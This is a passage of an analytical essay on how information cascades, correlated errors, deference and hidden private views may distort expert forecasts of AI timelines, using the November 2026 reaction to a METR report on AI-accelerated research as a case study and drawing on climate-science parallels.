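There is a 4/9 chance (2/3 × 2/3) that the first two people are both right, and a 1/9 chance that they are both wrong. A cascade that starts with two matching answers is therefore wrong one time in five. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the process starts again with the same odds. In the original paper, people toss a coin when the evidence balances, which raises the share of wrong cascades to two in seven.

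Copying makes sense for each person, because they would be wrong one time in three if they relied on their own evidence. But it makes the group less accurate. If 101 people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. In a cascade, 99 of them never reveal their evidence.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) reproduced the set-up with coloured balls as the private evidence and the same two-in-three odds. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which one was theoretically possible, and some led to the wrong answer.

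Cascades are also fragile. Even after a thousand people have said yes, the public evidence still amounts to only the first two answers. A published finding for no that was as strong as two people's private evidence would cancel those answers out, and the next person would again rely on their own judgment. Fairly modest news can therefore end a long-standing agreement within days.

The model fits yes-or-no choices, such as whether to join a field or leave a job, better than it fits probability estimates, because a yes-or-no choice hides most of a person's evidence and a probability hides less. In the example, a third person whose evidence points to no should put the chance of yes at 67%, while one whose evidence points to yes should put it at 89%. A listener can tell from the figure which evidence the speaker had, but only if the listener knows how far the speaker relied on other people, which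 forecasters rarely say.

### Double counting

An onlooker who doesn't know that a cascade has begun can badly overestimate the evidence. Suppose the odds start even and each independent yes doubles them. If ten people say yes and the onlooker treats their answers as independent, the odds seem to be 1,024 to 1. If the last eight people copied the first two, the real odds are 4 to 1.

The same problem arises with dates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a set of related forecasts is worth. Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate, so that their errors have the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average forecast is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/*k*.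 Setting the two equal gives

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 50 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, *k* is 50 ÷ 25.5, or about 2.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters count as | 50 count as | 1,000 count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average of their forecasts can never be more accurate than the average of 1/*r* independent forecasts, however many forecasters there are. If a typical forecaster is wrong by ten years, the average of 50 forecasts will typically be wrong by 1.4 years if their errors are independent, and by about seven years if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

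Forecasters can make correlated errors even if they have never met. For example, two forecasters who extrapolate the same chart will both be wrong if the chart is wrong. An observer cannot estimate the correlation from how closely people agree about one future event, because predicted dates that cluster around 2030 might be close to the truth or might all be far off. Estimating it requires a record of many resolved questions, which forecasters of AGI do not have.

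### Experiments on shared estimates

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people see each other's answers. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions about Switzerland, five times each, and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw no other answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and every individual answer for the last two.

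The students' first guesses varied enormously. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but their average guess was 2,644 because a few had guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which is less affected by a few huge guesses, was much closer at 132. When students could see other people's answers, their guesses drew closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. The truth tended to fall near the edge of the narrower range or outside it.

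That combination can mislead anyone who uses the spread of opinion as a guide to uncertainty. However, Farrell (2011), in *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd*, reanalysed the data and found that the typical student's own answer improved after seeing others' answers. As in a cascade, copying helped the person who copied without adding to what the group knew.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that the result depends on who listens to whom. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. They guessed once alone, then revised twice after seeing the average guess of their network neighbours. In some networks everyone had the same number of neighbours, while in others one person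 was connected to everybody else.

In the equal networks, the group's average became more accurate because people whose first guesses were good tended to change them less, so the rest moved towards them. If everyone had moved halfway towards their neighbours, the average would not have changed. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the central person's guess, so whether it improved depended on whether that guess lay in the direction of the true answer. If 39 people see only the central guess and everyone moves halfway towards what they see, the weight of the central person's first guess in the group's average rises from a fortieth to a half in one round.

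The student groups in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment also had no central member, but they did not improve. They were smaller, and a modest gain is harder to tell from chance in a small group. Neither experiment let people exchange reasons, as forecasters do in long reports and arguments. Exchanging reasons might spread evidence as well as conclusions. On the other hand, every participant made a first guess alone, whereas someone who takes up AI forecasting today has probably already heard several famous dates.

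### Deference about AI timelines

Sam Clarke (2022) observed in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that it had become fashionable to ask people concerned about AI for their timelines, and to have an answer. He thought that few of them had formed an independent impression, meaning a forecast based on their own evidence. He suspected that the community's forecasts came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", and that people might be mistaking each other's dates for separate evidence.

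If fifty people each copy one of ten independent forecasters at random, any two of them have a one-in-ten chance of copying the same person, so the correlation between their errors is 0.1. The average of their fifty forecasts is then about as accurate as the average of between eight and nine independent forecasts. If the ten forecasters have also influenced each other, so that their own errors have a correlation of 0.5, the fifty forecasts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

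Clarke worried that people would hold their dates too firmly, and that the community would think it had largely settled the question because its members kept hearing the same answers. Subgroups might also converge on a date just because their members talked to each other most, though he saw one advantage in this, that different groups would usefully plan for different dates. He offered all of this as a suspicion, and the figure of ten as an example. He also linked to a survey meant to find out whom people relied on.

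Ajeya Cotra was probably one of the people other forecasters relied on. Her 2020 report estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain. Clarke's examples of a clear answer include someone who puts their own numbers into her framework and someone who defers to her "because she seems to have thought the most about it". A reader replied that the same framework would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed for machine vision. If that criticism is right, everyone who relied on the report shared a bias towards dates that were too late.

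Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, claimed that information cascades were a main reason the community's timelines were so long. He had asked readers of one of his posts for the dates they would give on their own view and the dates they would give after considering other people's opinions, and the first set was noticeably earlier. He added that people with early dates often kept quiet about them, and that the wider public thought such dates strange. He called this weak evidence. The person he was arguing with feared a cascade in the other direction, in which people treated early dates as the consensus although nobody had defended them properly in public.

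Kokotajlo's poll has a selection problem, because people who read a post about how soon AI might arrive are not typical even of the community. But it measured the right thing, the gap between a person's independent impression and their final forecast, which shows whether deference moved the forecast earlier or later. In this group, deference moved forecasts later, which could have been a mistake or a sensible response to disagreement from people who knew things the respondents did not.

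### The forecasts of November 2026

Over about two weeks in November 2026, many well-known AI forecasters moved their predictions to earlier dates, prompted by METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wanted to know how much AI was already speeding up research and development (R&D) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

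Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an eleven-week investigation in which METR staff at Anthropic held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

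Outsiders could check little of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. But METR had criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

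AP (2026) reported the finding on the day it came out, 5 November. The next day, Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, called the finding the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that AI would have to make researchers about ten times faster to double the overall rate of progress, because research also depends on computing power and new ideas get harder to find. That was close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic staff were informally reporting.

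On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast to 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive that year unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Many things influenced their forecasts, but METR's report influenced them most.

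The report had contradicted their earlier numerical forecast. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress gave a date before the end of 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff reported gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI handles gave late 2027. Their main model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. These methods all depend heavily on data from one company or on METR's analysis of it, so their results don't independently confirm one another, and the formula for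 correlated forecasters applies to them too.

Other people moved in the same direction. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, reported on 12 November that he had updated strongly towards earlier dates. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explained that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. In a revised version published six days later, he added the condition "if we take the METR report at face value".

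The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who followed the reactions, reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thought it possible that AIs would take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI models lacked basic learning abilities that human workers have. By 24 November he had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, and he defended that view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

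Many of these forecasters work closely together. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for help with her modelling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that in August Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when estimating how quickly AI's help with coding was growing. In this case, deferring to them made him more cautious: Anthropic's surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he used five months because they thought growth was slower.

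### Objections to the November updates

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people updated too quickly. He makes several points about the evidence itself:

- METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research. People with late timelines often accept that it will, but doubt that an AI researcher could quickly learn every other kind of work, and the report has no bearing on that.
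- Anthropic may have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If it had expanded this at twice the usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.
- Google DeepMind had caught up on public benchmarks although its own figures on automated research looked less dramatic, which suggests that AI assistance does not yet decide who leads.

His remaining point about the evidence concerns the twelvefold speed-up, which came from informal polls in which Anthropic staff clicked an emoji. Tadepalli calculated that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back to an older model. Under the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up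 of about 1.3 times. Both his explainer and Cotra's had used the emoji polls to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration, so their agreement on that point isn't independent evidence for it.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. On this reading, the doubling METR measured might be the same one-off gain, arriving later at a different company.

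Tadepalli also called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric" and recalled posts about feeling physically ill when METR's results came out. The charge would be serious if forecasters updated a lot on evidence of fast progress and hardly at all on evidence of slow progress. Some evidence of both kinds appeared in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmark scores with new data on how OpenAI and Google used AI internally. The projected length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI had measured in its own work and 41 times what Google had measured.

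Updates that mostly go one way can have an innocent explanation. Todd found that most forecasters had recently expected too little progress, and people who start with dates that are too late will move them earlier as they learn more. But they should not need many revisions in the same direction, because a forecaster's revisions should not be predictable.

Mowshowitz made that complaint in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that he had changed his view only slightly, because AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for a new model, whereas Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On this account, the mistake was the earlier reluctance to change forecasts, although Mowshowitz also thought that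 some people were now overreacting.

The AI Futures Project's record is also evidence against a bias that only makes dates earlier. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. In August 2025, Greenblatt also judged progress to be slower than in the fastest scenario he took seriously, and only somewhat faster than the historical rate (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

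The Project's dates then reversed direction. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their medians earlier for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Most of their reasons were measurements, such as new models' scores on long coding tasks, but they also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that automated research would come even sooner. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

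However, these revisions do not rule out copying. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. If a group followed its most respected members, its forecasts would also move together in either direction.

### Telling copying from shared evidence

When many forecasters revise their forecasts together, they may be responding to the same strong evidence or to each other. In either case, they give new dates within days, in the same direction and for the same stated reasons. The theory of cascades even predicts a sudden shift after one public report if the earlier agreement rested on little evidence.

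People changed their views after METR's report and not after Anthropic's own statements, which is just as ambiguous. They may have sensibly waited for METR because it has fewer reasons to exaggerate than a company does, or they may have been waiting for somebody respected to go first.

How far a forecaster should update depends on how surprising the evidence would be if their earlier view were right. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to AI taking over AI research in 2027. They think METR would be 60% likely to report a doubling if that were about to happen, and 10% likely if it were not. The report should then raise their estimate from 20% to 60%. But if they find nostalgebraist's explanation plausible, they might replace the 10% with 30%, and the report should then raise their estimate only to 33%. People who made large updates may not have been following the crowd, but to justify those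 updates they needed a reason to think that METR's result would have been unlikely in a slower world. Much of the evidence on that point was redacted.

Forecasts that people wrote down after reading METR's report but before reading each other's would best show whether they were responding to the evidence or to each other. If these private forecasts moved as far as the public ones, copying had little effect. Checking forecasters outside the community would also help, because strong evidence should move anyone who studies it, including people with no friends among the specialists. Over time, people who respond to evidence should revise their forecasts once and then hold them until new evidence arrives, while people who respond to each other may keep moving theirs earlier without any news. If a later measurement shows that Anthropic's progress has slowed, the first group should also roughly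 undo their earlier revision.

Only fragments of this evidence exist. Patel's change of mind suggests that the report persuaded someone who had argued publicly for the other side. The forecasters' figures also differ. *Cold Takes* (Valentine, 2026), a post of 29 November, gives about a 20% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by the end of 2027, and puts Christiano's figure at 30%. Both are below the AI Futures Project's range of 35–65%. But Valentine warns that people on such forums tend to post only when they have something unusual to say, so the posted opinions vary more than members' beliefs do. This is almost the reverse of Janis's illusion of unanimity, and it makes public disagreement a poor sign of independent thinking.

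The philosopher Dan Williams, a sceptic about the speed of change, does not treat the forecasters' agreement as a reason to dismiss them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he writes that many people in these communities have "coalesced" around the view that superintelligence is close, but that they also have persuasive arguments and a better forecasting record than many of their critics.

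It was reasonable to change a forecast somewhat in November, even without considering anyone else's reaction. METR had new data, had been hard to convince in May, and had produced a result that the AI Futures Project's model had given a probability below 4%. How far to move is much less clear. Because so few people could see the underlying evidence, METR was in the same position as the central person in Becker, Brackbill and Centola's networks, and an error in its estimate would pass into every forecast that relied on it. Someone who has already changed their date because of METR's report should therefore change it again after hearing that Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project have changed theirs only to the extent that their analysis adds something the report did not contain.

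## The view that experts keep unorthodox forecasts to themselves

Experts can state a forecast they don't believe, or say nothing, whereas people in an information cascade sincerely adopt the answer they repeat. When experts hide their views, a field may seem united around a date that most of its members doubt. An outsider who collects its published forecasts learns what its members are willing to say, which may not be what they believe.

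### How a group can hide its own opinion

The economist Timur Kuran named one form of this behaviour preference falsification. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted on the economics website Econlib, he defines it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A private preference is what someone would express without social pressure. A forecast is a belief, so misreporting one is closer to what Kuran calls knowledge falsification, the deliberate misrepresentation of what one knows. The two often go together, because a researcher who pretends to share her field's priorities also has to hide the forecast that makes her doubt them.

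Keeping unorthodox forecasts private can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group wrongly believe that most of the others disagree with them.

Suppose ten researchers meet regularly to discuss a technology that their field expects in about fifty years. Seven of them privately expect it within twenty, but none will be the first to say so. Each of the seven initially gives each colleague a 40% chance of sharing this view. Each also overestimates the others' courage, and assumes that anyone who shared the view would speak up at half of the meetings. When a colleague says nothing at the first meeting, the chance that this colleague shares the view seems to fall to (0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6), or 25%.

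| Silent meetings | Apparent chance that a colleague doubts | Fellow doubters each expects | Actual fellow doubters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 25% | 2.3 | 6 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.7 | 6 |

After three meetings in which no one voices doubt, each doubter expects to have less than one ally in the room. Their arithmetic is correct, but they overestimate how willing other people are to speak. Someone who knew that doubters never speak first would learn nothing from the silence and would keep their estimate at 40%.

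A hidden majority can also appear suddenly. Suppose two of the seven would each speak after one other person had, and the other five would wait for two, three, four, five and six people respectively. At first, nobody speaks. Then one of the first two gets a permanent job, stops worrying about her reputation, and speaks. The second person joins her, and each new speaker prompts the next until all seven have spoken, though none of them has changed their mind about the technology. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part in them.

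A shift like the one in November 2026 could also come from experts revealing forecasts they had kept to themselves, besides shared evidence and copying. Some people who announced early dates after METR's report may have privately held those views for months. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a published forecast alone cannot rule it out.

In the example, the seven doubters keep early dates to themselves because the field's official date is late. If the field expected the technology in five years and the doubters expected it in fifty, they would be withholding late dates instead. One person may face both pressures. A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2045 might avoid the subject both in a university computer science department, where the date sounds wild, and at an AI safety workshop, where it sounds complacent.

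### Scientific reticence about sea level

The best-known argument that experts hide alarming forecasts comes from climate science. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, testified in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California's air regulator. He said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer challenged him to name a glaciologist who agreed in public. He couldn't do so on the spot, although glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in conversation and by email.

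Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, blamed scientists' reticence on a professional habit of caution that the rewards of science strengthen. Journals more readily accept papers that include plenty of caveats and do not go too far. When the glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, some scientists called him alarmist, and Hansen noticed that people saw them as more authoritative than Mercer. He believed that cautious scientists also got funding more easily. After his own 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research and criticised parts of the paper.

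These incentives discourage the striking forecasts that attract publicity. A forecaster who predicts a catastrophe may be more likely to get on television but less likely to get a grant.

Hansen's best evidence that experts keep unorthodox views to themselves came from his opponents. In the late 1980s he told Congress that human activity was already warming the planet, and many people objected at a scientific meeting covered by the journalist Richard Kerr. Participants told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A non-scientist friend of Hansen's read Kerr's article and concluded that Hansen had been wrong.

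The case that experts held back their forecasts is weaker for ice sheets. Hansen admitted that he could not see how to prove that glaciologists were being reticent. Some may have been worried but too unsure to defend a figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had left rapid changes in ice flow out of its 2007 projections. Richard Alley, a lead author, said openly that he and his colleagues had resisted pressure to extrapolate because they did not know enough. According to Kerr, new findings soon supported their caution, though Hansen thought critics were making too much of one Greenland glacier that had slowed down.

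A forecast that experts are reluctant to state may also be wrong. Hansen illustrated the danger of rapid ice loss by supposing that ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that this amount would double every decade. After nine decades the total would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm, or about five metres. He said he could not prove the ten-year doubling time. In his illustration, ice sheets add 4 cm between 2025 and 2035, or 4 mm a year. Since 2018 sea level has risen by about 3.8 mm a year from all causes, including the expansion of warming water, so ice loss would have to speed up a great deal to match his illustration.

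### Erring on the side of least drama

If climate scientists habitually understate what they expect, their published projections should be too mild more often than too severe. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise less than 2 mm a year, but it rose 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. Temperatures were close to the projections, but the IPCC's first report, from 1990, had projected too much warming. Across the three later reports, the errors were either small or on the mild side.

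Brysse and colleagues named this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. A simple fear of being wrong could not explain the pattern, because it would discourage errors in both directions.

They also interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry behind the warning was sound, but the late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. A severe Arctic hole did form in 2011.

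Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, described something close to knowledge falsification. He told the interviewers in 2009 that for many of the IPCC's recent scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than what the report contained. Neil Harris, another ozone scientist, said that IPCC reports had given too little emphasis to extreme possibilities. He thought authors had become more careful after the fossil fuel industry attacked Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity. Shanklin and Harris were describing their colleagues' views, and the review does not compare those colleagues' private estimates with the published ones.

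The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection shows how a group can publish a mild figure without anyone hiding a belief. Satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than the models predicted, but the IPCC assumed that ice flow would stay roughly constant and projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. It could have used the models with warnings attached, combined several rough methods or presented its figures as a probable minimum. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. Several IPCC authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement they could with the information available. They had said that the range left out rapid changes in the ice, but many readers took 59 cm as the worst case.

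Scientists may also sincerely believe the milder forecast. In the 1980s many palaeontologists resisted the theory that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, though no industry or government was pressing them to reject it. If climate scientists have the same resistance to dramatic claims, a secret ballot would produce the same cautious figures as a public report, so asking for their private opinions would not correct those figures.

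Other climate scientists deny that their field has underestimated climate change overall. Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* collects reviews of a 2019 article that accused them of doing so. Alexis Berg of Harvard wrote that warming had kept to the pace projected since the 1980s. He agreed that polar ice had melted faster than early predictions had suggested, but attributed the error to limited knowledge of ice sheets at the time. Amber Kerr of the University of California, Davis, added that the article had left out predictions that proved too high, including a 1979 estimate by Hansen and others that temperatures would rise by about 3°C by 2035.

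The IPCC's sea-level projections also look better over a longer record. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the panel's 1996 assessment put the most likely rise over the next thirty years at almost 8 cm, and that the actual rise was 9 cm. The assessment had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by more than 1 cm. A habit of choosing the less dramatic figure should have led the panel to underestimate both, so ignorance about ice explains the combination more easily.

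The most public voices on climate have meanwhile erred in the opposite direction. Across 79 dated predictions of climate catastrophe made over half a century, the predicted date was on average about 22 years away for those made before 2000 and 21 years away for later ones. The predictions whose dates have passed were wrong. A reader who heard only activists would expect disaster too soon, while one who read only official assessments might underestimate the loss of ice.

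### The former taboo on human-level AI

AI researchers had their own reasons to avoid dramatic forecasts. Researchers had made grand promises in the field's early decades, and the field had twice lost much of its funding when the results disappointed. In 2005 The New York Times reported that some computer scientists had avoided even the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like wild-eyed dreamers. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of the field, wrote in his 2009 history of AI that concern for respectability had led some researchers away from machines that would match human intelligence and toward tools that help people think. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, recalled that anyone who talked about general AI in those years risked seeming eccentric at best and delusional at worst.

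This testimony makes it likely that researchers kept quiet about human-level AI, but it does not establish when they expected it. Many may have ignored the subject because they thought it was a century away. Legg belonged to the small group who took AGI seriously, so he knew more about how people treated that group than about what everyone else privately believed.

If many AI researchers had been keeping forecasts of early AI to themselves, surveys that did not publish their names should have produced earlier dates than public statements did. AI Impacts found that the survey dates were instead about a decade later. That counts against a large hidden majority who expected AI soon, but it does not rule out a taboo on saying so, because the two sets of dates came from different people. A taboo would keep most researchers from making public forecasts and leave mainly the enthusiasts who did not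 mind ridicule.

The pressure has since weakened, and company leaders now announce early dates to investors. But the silence Kokotajlo described suggests that some pressure lingered even among people who worry about AI.

### Doubters in the AI-risk community

Someone who works on the risks of AI may find it easier to say that AGI is close than to say that the risks are exaggerated. Much of this work developed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and a few donors connected to the movement paid for a large share of it. A critic could therefore offend colleagues, friends and funders.

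Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reported that this had happened to them. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) argued that the usual ways of studying threats to humanity's survival were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They did not forecast when AI would arrive, so their experience is evidence about how the community treats dissent in general, not about whether experts hide their timelines.

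Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, wrote that the published paper was version 28 and had been through more than twenty reviewers, about half chosen because they were likely to disagree. She said many reviewers were helpful, but others accused her and her co-author of bad intentions, and some, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication because they feared that funders would take offence. She also said that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that several people had thanked them in private and agreed with them but asked not to be named.

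Funders replied in the same discussion. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, said he would be excited to fund detailed criticism and invited applications. A grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in his decisions, and another commenter said that whoever had warned them about angry funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", the largest of those funders. One reader thought the hostility may simply have reflected the paper's quality, because it covered too many subjects and passed over obvious counterarguments. Cremer replied that the paper was meant to list unanswered questions, and that nobody held more orthodox work to the same standard.

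A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, said he had looked hard for evidence that funders punished critics and had found none. Cremer agreed that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested it would not retaliate. She complained that people lower down, who influenced junior researchers' jobs, believed it would and acted on that belief.

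If she is right, the scholars misjudged what the funders thought, which is the same kind of mistake the silent researchers in the example made. The fear silenced people whether or not it was justified. A funder's public promise not to hold grudges may not end that fear, because a funder who did hold them would make the same promise. One anonymous participant in the discussion said that open disagreement would probably ruin their chances of a job or a grant.

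Defenders of the community point out that it publishes its critics and often applauds them. *Doing EA Better*, a long attack on the movement's culture that appeared on its main forum in January 2023, received 261 points from readers. But its authors used a pseudonym, so the other side could also cite it, as evidence of fear. When someone asked them for examples of criticism that fear had suppressed, they replied that there would be few, since the critics had never published. That is reasonable, but it means that a shortage of examples cannot count against their claim, even though examples would also be scarce if nobody were afraid.

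In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had questioned the classic arguments for AI risk, recalled that a few years earlier his colleagues had felt strongly that short timelines were more likely than not and that all the existing criticisms were weak. Opinions had since become more moderate, although little new evidence had appeared and many of the arguments that persuaded people had been available for a decade. He thought the community had deferred too much. He also agreed with a colleague that people had underestimated how uncertain and optimistic its prominent members really were, an example of pluralistic ignorance.

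Garfinkel warned that his memory might be exaggerated. Another researcher who had been there thought instead that few people had changed their minds, and that newcomers with different opinions had moved the average. But he too recalled "bizarre" deference in 2016 and 2017, when people passed around the rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines" without knowing who these people were or how short their timelines were. He also admitted that he had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, without ever discussing the subject with them.

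Someone who gives the community's date is hiding a forecast only if they have a date of their own and don't say that they are deferring. Garfinkel's account also doesn't imply that the community's dates were too early. He allowed that the newer, calmer opinions might be mistaken, and AI has since advanced quickly enough to make that a serious possibility.

### What a comparison of public and private forecasts would have to show

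Almost all the evidence for hidden forecasts is testimony, which can show that some people felt pressure but not how many did or how much it changed the dates they published. The comparisons of climate projections with outcomes do provide measurements, but only of the projections' accuracy, and scientists can make inaccurate projections without hiding what they believe.

A direct test would ask similar people the same question, some under their own names and some anonymously. Suppose 400 AI researchers agree to give a median date for AGI, using one definition, and the organisers randomly choose 200 to have their answers published under their names while the rest answer anonymously. If 30% of the named group and 42% of the anonymous group give a date before 2035, some researchers are probably hiding early dates, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. With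 40 researchers in total, the same gap could easily be luck. Random assignment prevents the groups from differing in who was willing to speak, which is the weakness of comparing surveys with public statements.

The researchers would also have to trust the promise of anonymity. Political scientists avoid this problem with a list experiment. Half of the participants see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I expect AGI before 2035". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of the second group agree with the extra statement, but no single answer reveals who does.

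A gap between anonymous and public forecasts in one community would not be enough to confirm the theory. Anonymous answers might be earlier because people take less care when nobody will hold them to a date. If fear of dissent is the cause, the direction of the gap should depend on the community's prevailing view. People should give earlier dates anonymously than publicly in a department that regards AGI as science fiction, and later dates in an organisation that exists because its founders expect AGI soon.

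To detect pluralistic ignorance, the organisers would also have to ask everyone what share of their colleagues expect AGI before 2035. If the typical guess were 15% and the anonymous answers showed 42%, the researchers would have misread their colleagues' silence and underestimated how many held this view. If the typical guess were close to 42%, they would already know what their colleagues privately thought, and any silence would need another explanation, such as fear of funders or the press.

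## The view that specialists expect change sooner because they know more

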